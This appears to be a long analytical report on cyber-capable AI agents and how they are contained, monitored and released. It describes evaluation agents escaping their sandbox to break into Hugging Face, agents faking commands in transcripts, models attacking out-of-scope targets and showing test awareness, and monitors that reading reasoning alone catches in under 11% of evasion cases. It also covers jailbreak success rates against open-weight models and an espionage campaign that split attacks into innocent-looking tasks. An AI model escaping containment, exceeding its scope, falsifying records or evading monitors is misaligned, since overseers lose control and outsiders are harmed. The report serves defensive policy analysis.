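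In a published test, OpenAI added tempting targets to the security systems surrounding ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result is hard to reconcile with AISI's invented scenarios, in which it attempted attacks on outsiders. Astra may also have suspected a test, since Forkast reports that Apollo Research, another evaluator, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort. Astra's result is encouraging but doesn't justify weaker containment.

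### Whether to go on running these tests

The main argument for the tests is that models have these abilities whether or not anyone measures them. Evaluations like these led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical and delay its release to strengthen the safeguards. A company that stopped testing would be guessing at its next model's abilities when it released it, and criminals might be the first to discover them.

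But the tests put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Hugging Face had to rebuild much of its infrastructure because of an experiment it knew nothing about. It has a capable security team, and a smaller victim might not have noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent further incidents.

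The tests seem worth continuing, but much of the risk in July came from features that added little to the measurement. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators need such tasks to measure progress in stronger models, but they can tell agents that some tasks may be impossible and give them credit for saying so. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is broken. Running fewer agents at once would also help, because agents found one another as a result of OpenAI starting tens of thousands together, some with enough budget to run for days.

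OpenAI has run ExploitGym again for GPT-6 Astra with the production safeguards off. Turning off the safeguards that refuse or block is defensible, since leaving them on would spoil the result, but a monitor that only observes does not affect the score. OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning during the July evaluations. It estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

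## Monitoring what an agent does

An allowlist or a test range is meant to make certain actions impossible. Action-level monitoring is meant to catch the first bad action that gets through anyway, in time to prevent the rest.

### From a command to an alert

Suppose the firm testing the photo website runs its agent on a copy of the site, and the agent decides to try the upload form. It writes out its reasoning, uses a tool to run a command that opens a network connection, and reads the output. These steps leave several records, and usually no single organisation holds them all.

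| Record | What it shows here | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Why the agent chose the upload form | The model's developer |
| Tool calls and results | The command the agent requested and the answer it received | The developer and the testing firm |
| Activity on the agent's machine | What actually ran, including programs started by the agent's own scripts | The testing firm |
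| Network traffic | Which addresses the machine contacted, and how often | The testing firm and the target's owner |

Keeping more than one record of an agent's actions helps because discrepancies between them can reveal false entries. Some of the transcripts METR reviewed after the July intrusion contained faked commands or results, which a log of the machine's activity could have exposed.

People can't read all this, so software screens it first. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes a multi-stage system in which classifiers pick out suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, reasoning and actions more closely. OpenAI says its monitors look for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round security controls, among other things.

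Simpler rules can also raise an alert. OpenAI's June 27 alert came from a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network ports to see which respond. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, decoys that no legitimate job needs to touch. For the photo website, the most useful rule would raise an alert whenever the agent contacts the real site instead of the copy.

An alert helps only if it reaches someone or something that can stop the agent. The scaffolding can hold back a single command, the testing firm can end the run, and the developer can suspend the account.

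### Checks before, during and after a run

| | Before each action | During the run | Across an account's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | One proposed action and some context | The sequence of actions so far | Many sessions, sometimes from several accounts |
| What it can prevent | That action | The rest of the run | Further use of the account |
| What it tends to miss | A harmless-looking step in an attack | An attack spread over many sessions | Damage already done |
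| Main cost to defenders | Delays and interruptions | Mistaken pauses | Stored data |

OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model reviews any tool use that needs extra permission before the agent carries it out. The second model can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. Actions that need no extra permission skip this review, so its value depends on which actions the operator requires permission for.

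Developers can also interrupt the model while it is writing. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 has classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it produces an answer. If the answer seems to be turning harmful, the system pauses it while a second check determines whether it should continue.

Account-level review is slower and draws on more evidence. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 lists "actor level enforcement" separately from the monitor that reads conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' ability to use context across conversations.

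### Why one request reveals so little

Any authorised test of the photo website would probably include scanning for running services and trying to log in with a password the agent had found. An intruder would do both too, and the commands and results could be identical.

The surrounding activity is more informative. If someone uses an account to scan one company's machines for a week, writes a report and then stops, they look like a tester. If they scan dozens of unrelated organisations and start copying out customer records, they are much more likely to be committing a crime. A large testing firm may have dozens of clients, though, so monitoring requires knowing who holds the account. The checks in trusted access programmes can also provide this information.

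Anthropic has tested which patterns identify its most dangerous users. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

The score adds three things: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so any zero makes the whole score zero. A criminal who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero under such a formula. The additive score still flags that user, but unlike a multiplied score, it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

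The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). An account's activity inside a network was a better guide to its risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one machine to another had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

All 832 accounts in the study were malicious, so the study doesn't show how well these signals separate attackers from defenders. Authorised red teams also move between machines. A monitor that treated this as proof of an attack would stop many of the people Anthropic's Red Team Access tier is meant to help.

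### The espionage campaign of September 2025

One account in the study scored 100, the maximum. It belonged to a group that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

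The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be doing defensive tests. Their scaffolding gave Claude a series of technical tasks that each looked legitimate by itself.

Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Human approval of each major step therefore doesn't show that an operation is lawful.

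Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. It reports that the attack's sustained nature eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't explain which signal came first. The account's overall activity was unusual. At its peak it sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, and Claude took in far more data than it produced as text because it was analysing stolen material. Anthropic cites these patterns as evidence of autonomy, and an account monitor could also use them as warning signs.

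Some of the harm was done before Anthropic understood the operation. Its investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude had collected passwords, searched internal databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. There is also evidence that the operators had given other teams lasting access, which those teams could keep using after Anthropic closed the accounts.

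Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Its report doesn't give the campaign's start date or separate the damage done before detection from any done during the investigation. MITRE, the organisation that maintains ATT&CK, dates the campaign to September 2025, which would mean it ran for at most about two weeks before Anthropic noticed.

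Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### What has changed since the campaign

Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers straight away and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks. By June 2026 it had added real-time blocking of prohibited requests on its most capable models. Guru and colleagues also describe work on signals that ATT&CK has no category for, such as an agent carrying out many steps alone or changing direction during an attack. The campaign used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did, but it stood out because an agent linked them into one operation.

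Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to people working alone. Public attack frameworks now provide much of the scaffolding.

One Russian espionage group used agents to check whether security products had recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A defender who looks only for known malicious files will struggle, because the files keep changing. Intruders' behaviour is harder to disguise, since they still have to log in, move around the network and take data out.

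In another case, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a legitimate customer, so an identity check at sign-up would have found nothing wrong. Only a change in how the account was used could have exposed the theft, and three weeks is a long time for such a change to go undetected.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months, and the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

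### Reading 17,000 actions

Monitoring has to keep up with the agent. After the July attack, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events to study. An analyst who spent 30 seconds on each event would need about 142 hours, or about 18 eight-hour working days, to read it.

The attack itself was shorter, lasting a little under 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13, according to times quoted by Schneier on Security. The roughly 17,600 recovered actions averaged one every 22 seconds. An analyst working around the clock and spending 30 seconds on each action would not have kept up.

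The actions also came in bursts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 actions for Saturday, July 11 alone. Reading them at the same speed would take one person 64 hours, or eight people an eight-hour shift each.

Software can reduce the amount people have to review. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, which would take 52 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Its own analysis agents processed the full log in hours. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but a monitor shouldn't discard the failures, because a long series of them is often the first sign that someone is probing a system.

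People can't review actions at this speed, so software has to be able to stop an agent before anyone has read the evidence, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and a defender's agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a job. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken stop is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a monitor that wrongly flags only about one harmless action in 100,000.

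The best automatic response is usually a pause that saves the agent's work, so that a person can restart it. A mistaken pause wastes some time and computing in a test range, but it can do damage in a live network, for example if the agent has changed half of a company's passwords and not yet updated the other systems that use them. A defender's agent should probably finish or undo such a step before it pauses, but an agent attacking anything outside its scope should stop at once.

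Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it left behind. In July, the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Besides stopping the agent, responders have to cancel stolen passwords, delete accounts it created and rebuild affected machines.

### What OpenAI's monitors would have caught

OpenAI states in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. The evaluation ran without them. The claim covers several safeguards, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

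The request classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers in ExploitGym. But every ExploitGym task asks for a working exploit, so the classifiers would also have flagged agents that stayed inside the sandbox and followed their instructions. This is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers could have picked out the escape.

The auto-review result is more relevant. OpenAI ran the reviewer on a set of the July transcripts, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. A reviewer can miss some steps and still stop an attack that depends on a chain of them. However, OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and its report doesn't include the number of harmless actions the reviewer flagged.

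OpenAI also tested the standard instructions and software that surround its models in products. With these in place, the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall to under 1% of its previous level. This kind of prevention would leave less for a monitor to catch.

OpenAI estimates that today's monitors, by reading the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was very open about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving its ability to find that kind of behaviour. An alert a little over a day before the July 11 break-in could also have come after the agents took over the Modal customer's application on July 9.

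OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents and had paid less attention to research runs. It now monitors training and evaluation runs of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. The response to an alert has set times:

- The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light.
- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
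- If they can't show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

The new rule would have paused the run within an hour of the July 19 alert, even if notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes. That deadline would have fallen an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

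The rule on doubtful alerts may matter more than the timing. Staff now need proof that an alert is false before they can let a run continue, a requirement that did not apply when they let the June run continue.

An agent can still do a lot in an hour. It could take about 320 more actions at the average rate for July 11, or 7,200 at the espionage campaign's peak rate of two operations a second. Automatic pauses are needed for the most serious alerts, but OpenAI's published plan so far provides for them only when staff fail to respond.

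### How reliable written reasoning is

Written reasoning was the most useful record in July because it can reveal an agent's plan before the agent acts on it, but it may become less useful. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI acknowledges the model is harder to monitor this way than earlier models. Forkast adds that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor reading only its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases.

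That figure comes from a deliberately difficult test, so it doesn't estimate everyday performance. It is still a good reason to rely on commands and network traffic as well, because an agent that leaves a plan out of its reasoning must still make a connection to contact a forbidden machine.

Few published figures show how well monitors work in ordinary use, though the rates for Anthropic's self-assessment check on Fable 5 do. OpenAI's incident report gives no false-alarm rate for its reasoning monitors or for auto-review, so a security team can't estimate how often either would interrupt legitimate work.

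### Who keeps the record

Account-level monitoring requires someone to store what customers send. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's 30-day retention rule for its Fable and Mythos models applies even when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Anthropic stores conversations because state espionage and data extortion may become visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

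Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned in June that the new rule overrode those contracts for Mythos-class models, with no way to opt out.

Security teams have a particularly strong reason to object to monitoring, because the log of a break-in can describe every weakness the intruder found. Hugging Face avoided the problem by using its own copy of an open-weight model, but that meant no provider could monitor the work.

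Anthropic has since softened the rule. On September 1, Axios reported that Anthropic had new safeguards for businesses, which the company considers equivalent to keeping no data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate.

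Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention for their own internal business applications. The offer excludes Mythos, the model with the fewest restrictions on security work.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system that runs automated checks across related conversations. The customer stores these conversations or encrypts them with its own keys. If the checks find a risk, OpenAI learns its type and severity but can't see the conversations. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI, for instance to appeal. OpenAI now lists the system in its developer documentation and requires customers who want to use it with zero data retention to set up their own storage.

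Sending flags to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key or an agent has gone beyond its instructions, but badly when the customer is the attacker, as in the espionage campaign. OpenAI at least receives a signal it can act on. Axios reports that Anthropic's system will also let the company police malicious use, but the announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would learn of misuse that a customer chose to ignore.

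A short signal also causes problems for honest defenders. "Offensive cyber activity, high severity" could describe a red team on an authorised job or a gang robbing a hospital, and OpenAI's staff can't look at the conversation to find out which. The red team may have to hand over some of its client's data to prove it had permission.

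## Which limits survive open-weight release

Most controls on cyber agents depend on the developer running the model, so they stop working once other people can run it themselves. For example, when Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to study a break-in to its systems, no provider could read its logs or refuse its requests. The same is true for anyone else who downloads the model and runs it on their own machines.

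### Each control on a stranger's machine

Suppose a stranger downloads a capable model, connects it to a free agent framework and tells it to attack the photo website. The website's testing firm uses the same model for its authorised test.

| Control | The stranger's copy | The testing firm's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Disappears | Works if the firm installs one |
| Identity check | Disappears | The firm decides which staff may use the model |
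| Output limit | Disappears | Works if the firm builds a service that returns only patches |
| Target allowlist | Lasts only if the stranger wants it | Works as it would with a closed model |
| Test range | Lasts only if the stranger wants it | Works as it would with a closed model |
| Monitoring | The developer's disappears, but the website can still watch its own network | The firm keeps all the records itself |
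| Trained refusal | Comes with the model, but the stranger can remove it | Comes with the model, and may obstruct the test |

Requests to a private copy of an open-weight model never reach the developer's servers, so the developer can't screen them with a classifier, check who sent them, limit the response to a patch or close the sender's account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the developer loses these options permanently, because people can keep and share copies whatever the developer later decides.

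Allowlists and test ranges survive open-weight release better because they sit outside the model. The testing firm's firewall drops a connection to an address outside the allowlist, whichever model opened it. A scope written only in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A firm that uses such a model has even more reason to enforce its allowlist in the tool or the network.

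Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is the only control that comes with downloaded weights, because its effects are stored in them. But AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse the training easily.

The safeguards on current open-weight models are weak even before anyone removes them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's Chinese developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with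 CyberDualEval, in which three open-weight models refused almost nothing.

### How far open-weight models trail

As long as the strongest models stay closed, their developers' controls cover the most dangerous abilities. The gap between closed and open models therefore gives defenders some time to prepare, and several groups have tried to measure that gap.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the leading models in cyber ability by six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases this estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index at the time. AISI had earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

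The best open-weight model is closer on general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

The US testing centre CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in mid-June, matched a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and one from December 2025 overall. It was therefore roughly four months behind closed models on cyber tasks and six months behind overall.

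| Measured by | Open-weight model | Cyber lag | General lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | | 177 days |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference between six months and three comes from the choice of model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the cyber estimate to October 16, before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the cyber gap may have narrowed since.

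The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the day it is counted. Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that reached an open model's score and counts the days since. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on September 1, so the lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out and 93 days on December 3, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it is always smallest on the open model's release day.

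*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally train on them.

Kimi K3, the July predecessor of K3.1 Pro, lagged in cyber ability relative to its general ability, though GLM-5.2 shows that this doesn't always happen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained the model on answers from Claude Fable, as the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has alleged. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so those answers would have included very little exploit work. If this is right, a filter on a closed model can also limit an open one, at least when the open model's developer relies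 on copying. The explanation is a hypothesis that depends on an accusation, so it is only weak evidence.

The comparisons also measure abilities that most people can't use, because the evaluators usually switch off the closed models' safeguards. For an attacker without special access, who still faces those safeguards, the gap in usable help between open and closed models is smaller than any figure in the table and may already be gone. Vetted defenders have a longer lead than Raschka's figures indicate, because those figures leave out models restricted to approved partners.

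### What evaluators found in 2026

AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that test particular skills, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. It stalled after step 11 of the network attack, matching a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

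The open models were also cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost matters because an attacker can try many targets, or the same one many times. (DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far, so the $1.19 bought less.)

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. NIST reports that the model reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack once in ten attempts. On a benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the most serious result measured is running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 never did this, while the leading models did it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

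GLM-5.3 narrowed this gap within weeks. In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. The news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model.

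These government ranges have no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. The simulated company network also contains a deliberate way in. Finishing such a range shows that a model can attack a small, poorly defended network once it has a foothold. Many real networks are also small and poorly defended.

### Attacking Firefox between the fix and the update

An experiment with real software better shows what an open-weight model can do for someone with little skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work on each Firefox version, using only information that was public when that version came out.

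GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each would have let an attacker steal a file from a user who merely opened a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the team had spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including a realistic test environment and earlier trials.

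The model needed an unpublished vulnerability, in addition to the published fixes, to attack the most recent versions. The team reported that vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. But the same model on a similar budget broke one browser and not the other, so the state of the target still matters.

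The researchers reached GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and described the work as a security exercise. No provider's safeguards stopped them. Those companies could have run classifiers on the requests, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Limits on open models are therefore weak partly because of choices made by the companies that host them, and partly because people can run private copies.

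### A 200-day lead and a 491-day repair

An official at ARPA-H, DARPA's partner in the AI Cyber Challenge, said healthcare takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a hospital's software today and a patch is ready at once. An open-weight model of the same ability arrives six to seven months later, around day 200. The average hospital system gets its patch on day 491, about 290 days after that.

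An average doesn't determine how many systems would be safe by day 200. If every unpatched system had the same chance of being patched on any given day, the share patched after *t* days would be 1 − e^(−t/491), or 33% after 200 days. With a lead of only 93 days, the general gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the share would be 17%.

Real patching is probably less even. Some hospitals update within days, while others have machines they can hardly update, and a few very old devices could account for much of the average.

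The comparison makes several other assumptions, and they don't all lean the same way.

- *Both clocks start together.* Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic's programme had reported by November, so many hospitals will have no patch to install when the lead begins. Their exposure would be longer than 290 days.
- *An equal score means an equal find.* A later open model might match the old closed model on a benchmark and still miss this particular flaw.
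- *Attackers wait for the open model.* They may steal access to a closed one, or find the flaw themselves.
- *The attacker can reach the machine.* A scanner on a separate hospital network may stay unpatched for years without giving a stranger any way to connect to it.

The lead also applies mainly to flaws that nobody has disclosed. Once a patch is public, an attacker can work backwards from it to exploit the flaw, which took GLM-5.3 at most two days in the Firefox experiment. A hospital has almost no lead on flaws that an existing open model can exploit this way.

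Other defenders can patch much faster. Google can fix a Chrome bug and release the patch in a day or two, so even a three-month lead gives it plenty of time to fix what its own models find. The same lead can be useless to a hospital because it takes so much longer to patch.

### Agents with published source code

Someone who downloads a model's weights also needs scaffolding to turn the model into an agent, and researchers have published a good deal of it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each presented a working penetration-testing agent. At least 21 of them (39%) released the source code.

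| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released source code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed offensive prompts but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Although 57% of the papers acknowledged that an attacker could misuse the agent, only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse. Most (91%) described safeguards for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in a sandbox. Those safeguards protect the laboratory, but someone who downloads the code can leave them out.

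Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of those that released neither. The audit measures only what researchers wrote, and they may have withheld code as a precaution for some of the 23 papers that didn't acknowledge dual use. It also excludes tools from companies and hobbyists, as well as programs that only generate exploits, so there is more public attack software than the audit counted.

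Only two of the papers warned that better models would make their agent more dangerous, yet a prototype that failed in 2024 may work once someone connects it to a 2026 model. If the prototype needs a commercial model, the model's provider can still refuse the requests, which Happe and Cito count as one of the remaining defences. That defence no longer applies once a capable open-weight model can do the same work.

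They also found that 17% of the papers had bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers reported telling the model's provider. USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, now requires researchers either to list their mitigations or to describe the risks they did not mitigate. All six conferences in the audit may reject papers that break their ethics rules. Happe and Cito doubt that this will be enough, because researchers can satisfy many of the rules by describing a danger without reducing it.

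Attackers use agent tools that others built for security work, as in the incidents the NCSC described in November. The attack framework exploit_agent ran partly on models on its operator's own machines. In July, the security company Sysdig reported what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). None of these cases shows how much less the attackers could have done if no open-weight model had existed.

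### The argument over release

Just after Hugging Face was attacked, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued that open models help defenders. He told Forlini that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refuse to look at malicious code or flag its account, and said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission."

The June export controls and the limits of trusted access have made permission to use models a problem for defenders, but neither can take away a model they have already downloaded. AISI, which worries about the risks of open-weight models, lists much the same benefits: users' data stays private, the model can be adapted for particular jobs, and no provider can change or withdraw it.

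Delangue also argues that attackers already have agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same abilities. He says open release is the fastest way to get them to defenders outside the biggest companies. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, as Forlini notes, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. A company that keeps its weights private can add a classifier or withdraw a user's access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Z.ai can do neither for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, people can keep using those copies for as long as the model is useful.

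Open release also gives attackers and defenders the model on the same day, so defenders lose the head start that slow organisations need most. An attacker can use a new exploit as soon as it works, while a defender still has to install a tested patch on every machine, a step that a better model may not speed up.

How much harm follows in practice is still disputed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argued in early autumn that an open model as capable as Claude Mythos would have been "fine". GLM-5.3 had reached that level, and more than a month later there was little public sign of disaster. Lambert expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trouble rather than a sudden jump.

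After a rush of critical vulnerabilities in October, including PHP2Shell, Lambert returned to the question. Lambert largely kept the original view but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated an expensive and difficult period for the software industry. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only if the attacker gets people to visit a malicious page.

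The events of October are poor evidence for either side. The researchers who found PHP2Shell used closed models from OpenAI and Google, so they would have found the flaw without any open release. A few weeks without reported attacks after GLM-5.3's release don't show much either, because the victims of a careful intruder may not know yet.

Much of Delangue's case doesn't require an open model that is good at attacking. Hugging Face needed only a model that would read hostile logs, and GLM-5.2 did that while trailing far behind the best models on exploits. An open model that is excellent at analysis and repair but poor at writing exploits would meet most defenders' needs, though not those of red teams. Moonshot has made one attempt at such a model, but whether anyone can build one is an open question.

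### Changing the model before release

Moonshot found that its model got better at exploiting vulnerabilities during training, although it hadn't set out to teach the model hacking. The company traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related data from both and kept the general coding tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

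It then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker loses very little by using the released version, because it still succeeds on about four tasks in five.

The figures, which come from Moonshot's own private benchmark, suggest that the ability to write exploits is closely tied to general coding ability, which casts doubt on the idea of a purely defensive open model. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material. Still, a limit created by leaving material out of training survives the download, because no instruction can bring out knowledge the model never acquired.

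Moonshot also follows a rule that an open release should be less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months, so that its weights never add to what attackers can already do. The rule is easy to check on a public benchmark but hard on a private one. It also makes the safety of each release depend on how quickly other companies release more capable models.

### Testing and staging a release

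A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with both of its recent models. It launched Kimi K3 on July 16 with the weights due by July 27, and K3.1 Pro on October 24 with the weights due by November 4.

Evaluators had enough time for a first test of Kimi K3 in the eleven days before its weights were due. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, with four days left, and reported that the model's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks. A hospital could do very little in those four days to protect itself.

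A longer stage would give more protection. The developer could let vetted defenders use the model for several months, send the model's findings to maintainers, and publish the weights only after the patches were out. Closed-model companies already do something similar with trusted access. The delay would hurt defenders who can't pass the vetting, the same people open release is supposed to help. A developer that waits may also lose users to one that doesn't.

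### Hosting companies and the law

Most people who use a very large open model rent access from a company that has the hardware to run it. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. The hosting company can check identities, run classifiers and close accounts, so it has most of the controls that the developer gave up.

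Hosts would need to want this, and the Firefox experiment suggests that few do so far. A strict host may also just push attackers towards a lax one, or towards rented machines on which they install the model themselves. The opportunity is also temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of the best systems within about a year, at which point attackers no longer need a host.

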